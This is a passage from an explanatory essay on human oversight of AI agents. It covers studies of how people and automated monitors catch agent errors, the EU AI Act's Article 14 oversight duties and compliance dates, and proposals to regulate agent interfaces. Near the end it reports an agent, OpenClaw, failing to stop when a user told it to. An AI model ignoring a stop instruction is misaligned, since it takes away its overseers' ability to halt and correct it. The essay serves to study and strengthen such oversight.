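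People and software also notice different things. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with a team of agents. The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. Errors that the person caught in others' work made up 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections in the three experiments, and the lead agent's shares were 18%, 25% and 22%. These figures leave out errors that nobody caught, but they suggest that a person's attention is most useful for questions that need knowledge of the subject, such as whether the shop's customers are still using a code.

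Automatic checks also have serious gaps. In a sample of failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, an agent, tool or checking program flagged a problem in only 31%, although 72% contained evidence of the mistake before its effects appeared. Agents or tools responded in 34 runs but never fully removed the fault. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the false assumption behind the mistake. The sample excludes runs that a check saved from failure, so it can't show how often checks work.

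Bainbridge also asked who would notice when the alarm stopped working. Testing the automatic reviewer with planted errors is part of the answer, and it is far cheaper than testing people. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tests an AI supervisor in a similar way. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor lets the agent proceed or replaces the action with another. It loses marks for missing a mistake and for interfering with a run that would have succeeded.

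Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automatic checks for matters that need no judgement, so the two sides partly agree. They disagree about how automation affects the people who supervise. Bainbridge warned that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder, so a shopkeeper who sees only five hard cases a day might slowly become worse at them. No study cited here has followed people who supervise agents for long enough to find out. The evidence that people do routine checks badly is much stronger, so it makes sense to automate those checks now, have people still do some by hand for practice, and measure whether catch rates on the hard cases fall.

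### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will require human oversight for some AI systems. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
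- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar control that brings it to a halt in a safe state

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, two qualified people must also confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

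Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and a system is not high-risk merely because it is an agent. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary of this year's amendments, stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services must comply from 2 December 2027. Systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates must comply from 2 August 2028. Under the original timetable, all the Act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, mentions delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations. Article 14 would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants but not the shop's agent.

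The article sets no minimum catch rate and no maximum time to stop. The procedure above could supply evidence for most of the article's requirements, since the stop test covers the safe halt and the restoration test covers reversing an output. Awareness of over-reliance is the weakest of these requirements, because participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study knew the supplied checks were incomplete and still missed most of the hidden errors.

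### Regulating the interface

In December 2025, Feng and colleagues proposed that governments regulate the interfaces of agents directly. They identified six features as possible requirements:

- visible reasoning, plans and actions
- controls for interrupting the agent and taking over
- a mode that makes the user watch sensitive work
- rules that users can write themselves
- a memory that users can inspect and edit
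- a display showing that the agent is in a sandbox, and whether the sandbox is still secure

Several countries already require marketing emails to include a one-click unsubscribe button, and accessibility laws set standards for software. A rule requiring a working stop button can also change what lies beneath the interface, because the company has to build a harness that can stop the agent. Feng and colleagues add that regulation would prevent developers from dropping useful features for convenience or under market pressure, and two months later Anthropic removed file names from Claude Code's default display.

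That case also shows how easily a company could meet a badly written rule. "Read 3 files" makes an action visible, but it doesn't help anyone notice that the agent opened the wrong files. Feng and colleagues similarly warn that a poor measure of a sandbox's security may falsely reassure users. Their review of 22 existing systems shows that companies can build most of these features, but not that requiring them would prevent harm.

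They recommend starting with features that companies have little commercial reason to build, such as a display of how secure a sandbox is. This reasoning is sensible, but they admit that nobody yet knows which measurements the display should use. Stop controls would be a better starting point, because an inspector can check that no new action starts after a stop and that actions already running end safely. OpenClaw's failure to stop when Summer Yue told it to suggests that commercial pressure alone doesn't guarantee working stop controls.

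Feng and colleagues also want national AI safety institutes and independent evaluators to verify that a required feature exists and works as expected. For features meant to help people notice mistakes, the evaluators would have to test people as well as software. A regulator could require companies to publish both catch rates and false block rates. The evaluator should choose the planted errors, because a company could pick easy ones.
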